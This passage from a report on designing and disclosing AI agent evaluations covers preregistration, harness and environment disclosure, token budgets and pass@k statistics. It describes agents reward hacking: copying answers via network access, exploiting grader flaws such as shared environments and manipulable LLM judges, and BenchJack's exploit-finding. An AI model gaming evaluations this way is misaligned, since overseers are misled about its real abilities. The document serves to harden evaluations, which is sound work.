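Vaccaro's template covers most of the same items and adds a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun. Its most useful part for agent evaluations is the disclosure of pilot testing, where researchers state how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know about it because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to produce the expected pattern. Researchers can still lie on the form, but Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially if they also have to share the raw outputs.

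The template also allows plans that depend on early data, provided the researcher writes the rule first. For instance, the researcher might give the model a longer context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. Anyone who plans to test several models or prompts must list and report them all, because a result shown in three models is much better evidence if only those three were tested than if the researcher tested six and did not disclose the others.

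*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six successive phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before the main data collection. At the end of the sixth, they add the final report to the registration and explain every deviation from the plan. The registration can be public or private. Reviewers who comment on a plan before the work starts make it harder to register a finished study as if it were new.

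PREP-Eval suits almost any AI system, so it leaves the evaluator to decide how much elicitation is enough and what score should cause concern. METR's example protocol gives more guidance on those decisions, but only for the risk from AI systems that can carry out harmful tasks on their own. It uses separate tasks for improving the harness and for the final test, and sets a token budget of at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take people, adds up the agent's success rates across the levels to get L, and calculates a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. An agent that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and nothing on the last two has L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. A developer can decide in advance which precautions to take at a given horizon.

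METR intended a small, experienced team to be able to complete the elicitation within a month, and acknowledges that the tasks measure general engineering and research ability more than the steps of any particular threat. A team could use PREP-Eval for the timetable and METR's document as a model for the technical content.

Neither replaces a registry. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public system that gathers evaluation results into standard records. Its framework includes preregistration, but the cards draw mainly on what evaluators have already published, so they leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

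### Two studies that registered their plans

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to stop researchers who use language models to classify data from adjusting the prompt until the result looks right. The researcher refines the procedure on current models, registers it with a definition of which future models qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model released. Because that model isn't available when the procedure is registered, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it.

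They tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews written in 2020 came from an AI (they assumed none), and how often people's food diaries showed fewer calories on the second of two days (about half). They ran 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a configuration as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries.

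The plan was registered on 25 March 2026, after 14 of the models had been analysed. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a hack on the preceding model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary figure needs careful interpretation, because 53% is so close to 50% that chance alone will often produce a hack. In the full table of results, about 24% of all valid diary results crossed the line, and hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time. Choosing a configuration because it had worked before therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage. This is the method's intended effect, but a hack that was mostly noise is easy to defeat. On the reviews, hacks carried over 26% of the time, against a base rate of 12%, so some of the advantage survived. The method weakens this kind of manipulation, but it may do less against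 a heavily biased prompt that works on every model.

A harness tuned on older models may fail to elicit what a new model can do, so safety evaluators measuring capabilities still need to do some tuning on the model they are testing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a registered randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Like other uplift studies, it measured people's performance rather than an agent's, but it is a good example of a registered primary outcome. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was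 completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not significant (P = 0.759).

The same data showed a more striking result among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of those with AI, 79.7% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). Without a registered outcome, a researcher could have presented this as the main finding, but Hong and colleagues reported it as a secondary result. They also fitted a model that pooled the tasks, and labelled it as post hoc. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

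Registering the primary outcome couldn't make it informative when almost nobody achieved it. With nine successes in total, the trial's results are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters. If a pilot had shown such low completion rates, the researchers might have registered an easier outcome.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for planning similar trials. They cover whether the outcome measures the right ability, whether AI access caused the difference, to whom the result applies, whether the statistics support it and whether outsiders can check the work. Under the guidelines, researchers should register the protocol and analysis plan in advance, keep a public version history and document deviations as they happen. They should also monitor whether people in the control group use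 AI anyway. For new claims about AI's effects, the threshold is p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The cell-growing result would not have met this stricter threshold. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study.

### Three objections

Evaluators can't fix the harness in advance, because elicitation consists of trying things until the agent performs well. The protocol should therefore separate a tuning phase from a registered final phase. During tuning, evaluators can change anything but use only tasks set aside for tuning. They then freeze the configuration, register it and run the final tasks once.

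*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2023) describes a similar scheme for machine learning. Researchers register the problem and the metric before training a model, and register again before using the test data. Machine-learning researchers tried the scheme on a practice problem, and several of them might have produced biased estimates without it. If the final runs of an agent evaluation expose a flaw in the harness, the evaluators can fix it and report the scores from before and after the fix. If the second score is higher, it may well be the better estimate for a capability claim, but readers need to know that it came second.

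Release schedules are a harder problem. Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short timelines, but they consider it most valuable for high-stakes decisions. The decision to release a model is often high-stakes and made on a very short timeline. But much of the protocol doesn't depend on the new model. A developer can settle the tasks, the outcome and the decision rule months ahead, then add the model version and final harness on the day. Carro and colleagues also note that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations. Thomas and colleagues' method involves waiting for a release, but the median wait was only 10.3 days at the pace of releases during their study period.

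A public protocol might describe an attack or reveal an unreleased model, and its task list could end up in training data. Evaluators can instead deposit a sealed, timestamped copy with a third party, such as a government institute or an auditor, and publish it later with the dangerous parts removed. Carro and colleagues allow for such deposits.

A sealed plan is easier to abuse than a public one. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, lets an evaluator prove later that the text hasn't changed, but it doesn't stop them from publishing hashes of ten different plans and revealing only the plan that matched the results, or none if the results were bad. The third party should therefore hold the full text and keep a public, numbered list of each evaluator's deposits, with a date by which each plan and its result must be published.

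## Describing the agent, its tools and its environment

A sealed protocol proves little if it calls the tested agent only "GPT-5.5 with tools", because the evaluators could later run almost any configuration under that name. Readers of the final report also couldn't tell which configuration was tested. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that a result should be attributed to the combination of the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that gives the agent its task and its authority to act.

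### What identifies the agent

Readers need nine facts about the agent, and each can affect the result:

- The exact model version, the company serving it, and the dates of the runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice. *AIChipBench* (2026), a test of agents that design AI chips, requires the identifier that the provider returns, which can differ from the name the evaluator typed. The connection matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.
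- The reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so readers can't correct for a missing setting by assuming that more thinking helps. Evaluators should also check that the setting reached the model. Epoch AI found one provider where it did not, and the model performed the same at all three levels.
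- The full system prompt. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that Claude models worked better when the prompt set a target such as "make 50+ tool calls". With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached the target.
- The harness and its version, preferably with the code. Anthropic distinguishes this from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records runs and adds up scores. That evaluation software needs a version number as well.
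- The tools, including the format in which the model has to call them. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate tools that did the same jobs, as Gupta and colleagues report.
- Memory and context handling, meaning what the harness keeps when a run grows longer than the model can read at once. *SkillsBench* (2026) kept 8,000 tokens and dropped the oldest turns, while *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) allowed a million. Under the shorter limit, an agent may lose what it learned early in a long task.
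- Retries. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, treats the retry policy as part of the agent and compares results only between runs that share it.
- Helper agents, such as a second model that plans the work or criticises drafts. If the helper is stronger than the model named in the report, readers will credit the named model with the helper's work.
- Active safeguards. In *RSIBench-Infra*, a provider's safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 of 20 tasks that involved nothing more dangerous than tuning AI software. Its averages cover only the other ten, so readers can't fairly compare them with the full averages of other models.

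### Harness effects on safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes one of the largest controlled tests of whether the harness changes safety scores. Six models from six developers answered 2,617 questions, both directly and through three harnesses. The questions came from four benchmarks, which tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, refusal of the right requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses).

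The first harness, ReAct, let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once. The map-reduce harness split each question into parts, sent them to separate "workers", and combined their replies.

Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis before collecting data, along with a margin for equivalence testing. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero, and a small study may fail to do so even when the difference is large. In an equivalence test, the researcher first names the largest difference that would be too small to matter, here 2 percentage points in either direction. The researcher can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside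 that margin, so a small, noisy study fails the test because its interval is too wide.

| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

The results for ReAct and the multi-agent harness are statistically different from those for direct questioning, but the differences are small enough to count as equivalent. Both can be true because a large study can detect a difference too small to matter. The right margin for equivalence depends on the behaviour being measured. A margin of 2 percentage points is reasonable for scores near 75%, but it would count a rise in an agent's sabotage rate from 0.1% to 1.5% of runs as no change.

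The pooled figures also hide large effects that cancel out. The multi-agent harness cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias benchmark questions that come with a passage containing the answer, while it raised scores on misconceptions and sycophancy. Only four of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce seemed to leave sycophancy unchanged on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Someone who tested one model without a harness could not cite the pooled result as evidence that the harness would make no difference.

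Much of the drop in safety scores under map-reduce came from a change to the questions. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the harness usually dropped the answer options before passing the parts to the workers. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their lost score, and Llama 4 recovered none. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that map-reduce made the models themselves less safe.

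This led Gringras to test the format separately, with five models and 220 questions that each had a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. On sycophancy, the change of format reordered the models:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, multiple choice | Non-sycophantic answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
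| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

A developer could choose the format in which its own model ranks first. But some of the gap may come from the grading, since a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras also calls the experiment exploratory, because its design was fixed in advance but not registered.

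The study is a good example of disclosure. Gringras lists the departures from the plan, including a configuration error that capped every answer at 1,024 tokens and a first set of "sycophancy" questions that turned out to test factual knowledge. The exclusions include 2,000 answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, so Gringras repeated the analysis excluding that model, and the drop under map-reduce shrank to 5.6 points.

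However, answering short questions is very different from working for hours in a computer network. Only about a quarter of the ReAct records with step data contain a tool call. The small ReAct effect is therefore weak evidence about agents on long tasks, where the harness does far more.

### Harness effects on longer tasks

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a registered comparison of three harnesses on 139 of its questions, with five models and three attempts per question. One was a standard ReAct loop. In another, a planner divided the task, an actor carried out the parts, and a rater reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan and then executed it.

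Excluding runs damaged by a provider error, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. If those runs count as failures, the largest gap between harnesses for Opus falls to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the largest gap on the same questions was 6 points.

The 28-point gap also mixes the effects of the tools and the structure of the loop. Starace's plan required the same tools in every harness, but the ReAct harness kept its original web browser and had no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. Opus gained about as much over ReAct from either planning harness, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Comparing the two planning harnesses is fairer because they shared their tools. The structure of the loop can change the score by around ten points for one model and hardly at all for another. On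 the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with the complete plan and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 84.3%, respectively.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true only on the easier questions. The gap between the best and worst harness on those questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a better model will make up for a poor harness.

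The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) provides broader but less controlled evidence. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. A harness built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. On web tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models with SeeAct, so using either harness for every model would have favoured one developer.

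HAL also showed the general-purpose harness 13 points behind the specialised one on airline customer service tasks that used the booking database, but *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced that gap to an error in the evaluation software. The benchmark graded a run only if the conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that ending. The software graded 98% of the specialised harness's runs and 51% of the general-purpose harness's, and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, matching the specialised one. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and now warn readers not to compare those results directly. The correction doesn't apply to the results on scientific papers or software.

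Even updating the grading code can change a ranking. Liu regraded saved transcripts from another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, with an updated grader, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In a different part of the benchmark, the regrading command misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

Some score differences between harnesses are no larger than the chance variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts on a coding benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. A 3-point gap between harnesses from single runs would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi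 K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, which is too much to dismiss as noise.

### What identifies the environment

The description should start with the software image, a saved copy of the operating system, programs and files that each run starts from. Evaluators should give its exact version, because a task can break when a package or website changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had already passed human review and tests for exploits, and found problems in 28 of them. In about 12 of those, something outside the task had changed after release. Repairing the tasks raised accuracy by more than ten points in some cases and moved agents by up to three places, though the overall ranking stayed much the same.

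**Hardware limits** cover processors, memory, disk space and time. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised success rates by roughly 5–10% across models. Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses with GPT-5.4 and shrank a 30-point gap to 5 with GPT-5.4 mini, so much of the better harness's apparent advantage was speed. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic study, which found that infrastructure settings alone can shift agents' coding scores.

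These effects are as large as many of the differences developers advertise between models. The report should therefore give every limit and state whether the system enforces it. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, each container had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but nothing stopped agents from exceeding it. The services that host these containers also enforce memory limits differently, so the report should name the service used.

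An agent with **network access** can look up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran a benchmark of real software bugs for Cursor, which makes coding agents. When agents could not see the project's later history or reach most of the internet, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point, so an environment that was strict enough for one generation of models may be too open for the next. The drop is only a rough measure of copied answers, because the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web.

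A rule in the prompt does not replace a technical barrier. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a test of specialised system prompts, told agents not to look up external datasets but left their internet access open. *FDE-Bench* (2026), in which agents configure software deployments, routed the agents' traffic through a logged proxy that allowed access only to software registries. Evaluators can use such a log to check which sites the agents contacted.

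The report should also list the agent's **credentials** (its accounts, passwords, keys and permissions) and state whether any of them work outside the test. These determine how much harm the agent could do. An agent with read-only access can't delete files, so the absence of deletions in its test isn't evidence of restraint.

The environment's **starting state** and how it is **reset** between runs affect whether the runs are independent. The hosting service in *Scientific Agents* sometimes reused containers and cleared only the working directory, so installed packages and temporary files could remain for the next agent. Agents installed packages in 90 runs. *Scientific Agents* found no sign that any agent read another's results, but it recommends a fresh sandbox for every run. *SkillsBench* deleted each container after use.

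Services can be simulated or live. A simulated customer is usually another language model, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of model can noticeably change the score, so the report should include its version and prompt. For live services, readers need the dates of the runs, because a website may change between two agents' runs. Zhu and Cai also note that a single short command to a live service can affect a real bank or hospital, whereas evaluators can reset even a very large simulation.

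Evaluators should also list the known differences between the test and real use. A simulated company may have no colleagues who notice odd behaviour. A simulated network may have no defenders, which makes an attack easier than it would be in reality, while missing tools can make it harder. The report should therefore state the likely direction of each error.

### Flaws that let an agent score without doing the task

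An accurate description of the environment can still hide a flaw in its design. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The grader executes code or data that the agent supplied.
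- The agent's text can manipulate a language model acting as judge.
- Loose text matching accepts wrong answers.
- Gaps in the grading logic let an agent pass without completing the task.
- The grader trusts test results or other output that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than the task requires.

BenchJack is a system that guides a coding agent through a benchmark's code to find exploitable flaws and prove that the exploits work. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

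These figures describe the worst case, because BenchJack was looking for flaws, whereas most agents under test are only asked to do the task. A high score on an exploitable benchmark can still be valid. But agents also find shortcuts unprompted, as in the coding runs that Jain examined, so evaluators need to read transcripts as well as inspect the environment.

Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, handling of the agent's input, language-model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh covers attacks that evaluators should run on the benchmark themselves before release. A report could include the completed checklist and the benchmark version it applies to, since a later update may introduce new flaws.

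Repairs worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack ran again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on those four, and BenchJack could no longer exploit two of them at all. Patches often failed where the agent and grader ran in the same environment. Evaluators who use that design should move the grader to a separate machine before fixing individual bugs.

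### One shared harness or a tuned one

The claim in the protocol largely determines whether to use a shared harness, which suits comparisons between models, or a tuned one, which suits claims about the most a model can do. Comparing models in tuned harnesses also measures the skill and effort of the people who tuned them, and Epoch AI warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

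A shared harness may understate models' ability less than expected. Gupta and colleagues built one harness that matched or beat the developers' published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and coding benchmark, counting a match when the published score fell inside their 95% confidence interval. But they adjusted prompts and tool formats for different model families, so the result supports a shared loop with small adaptations more than an identical set-up for every model. A developer's published score may also be lower than the best its model can achieve.

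Evaluations need especially clear labels when only some of the models share a harness. *RSIBench-Infra* tested GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and five other models in OpenCode. It is reasonable to compare the five models in OpenCode with each other, but a comparison of Astra with Claude is between two complete products, each combining a model and a harness.

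Evaluators who use a shared harness should explain why they chose it, what they changed for each model, which models its builders developed it on, and which useful features it lacks. Those who use a tuned harness should publish the protocol's development history separately for each model, along with who did the tuning and how long it took. Uneven tuning effort is easy to miss. Starace notes that in their work on time horizons, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others.

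Underestimating a potentially dangerous model is usually worse than overestimating it when deciding whether to release it, so the main result should come from a tuned harness. Evaluators can add a baseline from a public harness with the same budget so readers can compare the result with other reports. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. A second harness also shows whether the score changes much with the harness, and running a sample of the tasks is often enough to check this.

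### A filled-in disclosure

The description of the agent and environment for the invented 60-task cyber evaluation could look like this. The token and time limits appear separately, with the budget.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of 2 November on the developer's own servers. Runs took place from 10 to 13 November. The returned identifier matched in every run. |
| Reasoning setting | Highest available. Server logs confirm that the model received it. |
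| System prompt | Full text attached. It tells the agent that the exercise is authorised. |
| Harness | Version 15, code lodged with the outside institute. Two engineers tuned it for three weeks on the 20 tuning tasks. |
| Baseline | On the tuning tasks, the model succeeded in 18% of runs in an unmodified public harness and 29% in version 15. |
| Tools | Command line and web browser, definitions attached. |
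| Memory and context | Above 400,000 tokens, the model summarises its older steps. The task text always stays in view. Nothing carries over between runs. |
| Retries | The harness resends a failed model request up to three times. It never repeats the agent's commands. |
| Helper agents | None. |
| Safeguards | No filters, and a model version trained not to refuse. The public version will have filters and refusals, so the score does not describe it. |
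| Evaluation software | Version 4.2 throughout. The grader runs on a separate machine. |
| Software image | One fixed image per task, exact versions attached. No updates during runs. |
| Hardware | Four processors, 16 GB of memory and 40 GB of disk per run, all enforced. Three runs reached the memory limit. |
| Network | The agent can reach the simulated network and a local copy of a software registry. A firewall blocks everything else and logs each attempt. |
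| Credentials | One ordinary user account on the first machine. No password or key works outside the test. |
| Starting state and reset | A new virtual machine for every run, deleted afterwards. |
| Services | All simulated. No person or model plays a defender. |
| Differences from real use | No defenders or alarms, which probably makes the tasks easier. No commercial hacking tools, which probably makes them harder. |
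| Flaw check | An outside specialist completed the 30-question checklist on 6 November. The evaluators fixed two flaws before registration. |

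## Reporting how much the agent was allowed to spend

The invented cyber evaluation limits each run to 5 million tokens or 8 hours. Readers also need to know how often the agent reached a limit, so they can judge whether its failures come from a lack of ability or from the limits.

### Five kinds of limit

- **Tokens** are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The harness usually sends the model its whole context at every step, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of context gets through 10 million in 100 steps, even if it writes very little. Token limits matter most on long tasks with many tool calls. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets. When models got no feedback on their answers, about a third of runs on command-line tasks still used up their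 10 million tokens. On medical questions, none did.
- **Steps**, or turns, are single exchanges between the model and the harness. A step limit tends to stop agents on tasks made up of many small actions, such as clicking through a website. One step can be a short command or thousands of tokens of reasoning.
- **Attempts** can be separate runs or repeated answers within one run. They matter most for short questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated answers raised the score by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 when they did not. The report should therefore state what the agent learned after a wrong answer.
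- **Wall-clock time** matters when the agent has to wait, for instance while software compiles. It also depends on how fast the provider's servers are, so two models with the same time limit may get through very different amounts of work.
- **Money** more often limits the whole evaluation than a single run. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they estimated that testing it would cost $20,000.

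A report that gives a token limit should define which tokens count toward it. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. The difference can be very large for an agent that rereads its context at every step.

### What larger budgets revealed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack. According to OpenAI, raising the budget in AISI's range evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. It is probably relative, because in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the second-best model averaged only 16 of the 32 steps (50%)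 in one range, The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens, which is too low for a gain of 59 points.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it had tested by July finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have reported that none of them could do it. These scores no longer reflect the best agents, since AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a harder range in every completed run.

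If a run counts as a success when the agent succeeds at any point, a score from a limited budget is a lower bound on the score from a larger one, because extra tokens can't undo a success. This isn't true if only the final answer counts. McFadyen and colleagues found that models answering medical questions often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Their results also show that the gain from a larger budget varies greatly between benchmarks:

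| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

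The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks. For the two benchmarks with a range of usual limits, the gain is measured from the top of the range. This explains the apparent conflict with AISI's July summary, which reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. AISI started from 1 million tokens, and most of the improvement came before the budgets reached the top of the usual range. A claim that more budget did or didn't help is therefore hard to interpret without both the starting and the final budget.

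AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. That would make cyber evaluations especially sensitive to the token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

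### Drawing the curve

A curve of score against budget shows whether the score was still rising when the runs stopped. It needn't require extra runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one set of long runs gave them the score at every smaller limit. This works if the agent isn't told its limit, because an agent that is told it has little left may work differently.

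They also propose a numerical test for whether a curve has levelled off:

g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the current rate of gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and they call anything below 1 weak growth. Evaluators can't apply this threshold to small evaluations with much confidence. In the invented evaluation, with 240 runs, a single success in the second half of the budget gives g = 1.4. Finding no late successes would be encouraging but could easily be luck. A flat curve can also result from a step limit, a timeout or a harness that manages long contexts badly.

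A low token limit distorts results most on the longest tasks, because agents run out of tokens on those first. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that an agent can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

There can still be good reasons to choose a low limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. But AISI's later work found that the trend depends on the limit. For models from the past year, it was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so even a comparison over time should include more than one limit.

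### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 2% of runs and each run costs $5. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each run costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, the expected cost per success is $5 / 0.02 = $250. A report that gave only the 2% would make the agent look far less useful to an attacker than it is. The $250 is an average, so some attackers would spend more, and about one in twenty would still have failed after 148 runs and $740.

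Now suppose the 2% is an average over many tasks, where the agent succeeds in 4% of runs on half of them and never on the rest. After 100 runs per task, it has solved

½ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 49%

of the tasks. The total cost divided by the number of successes is still $250, but no attacker faces that price. On half the tasks a success costs $125 on average, and on the other half no amount of money is enough. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to calculate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, for each task before averaging. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in real data. On any one task, the chance of repeated failure fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average over all tasks improved much more slowly because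 a few tasks had tiny success rates.

Evaluators don't know the true success rate on a task, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, which illustrates why Chen and colleagues warn against it: on average, it comes out too low.

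The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- **There are at least k runs per task.** Four runs can't show what an attacker would achieve in 100. If the true success rate is 2%, all four will fail 92% of the time. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, offer a way to extrapolate by fitting a distribution of success rates across tasks. It predicted results at high k better than earlier methods, but it assumes that every task has some chance of success, so it could badly overestimate an agent that can never solve half of them.
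- **Each run is a fresh try with the same chance of success.** An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than pass@k suggests.
- **Something can identify the successful run.** Chen and colleagues' coding model solved 77.5% of problems when tests could pick a working program out of 100, but only 44.5% when they chose the one program to which the model gave the highest average probability. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but a beginner following laboratory instructions may not know which of ten versions is correct.

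With a fixed budget, more attempts also leave fewer tokens for each. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that one run of 5 million tokens solved 42% of questions on average, while ten runs of 500,000 solved 61%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split. A report that gives only the total budget omits how it was divided among attempts.

### Matching the budget to a threat

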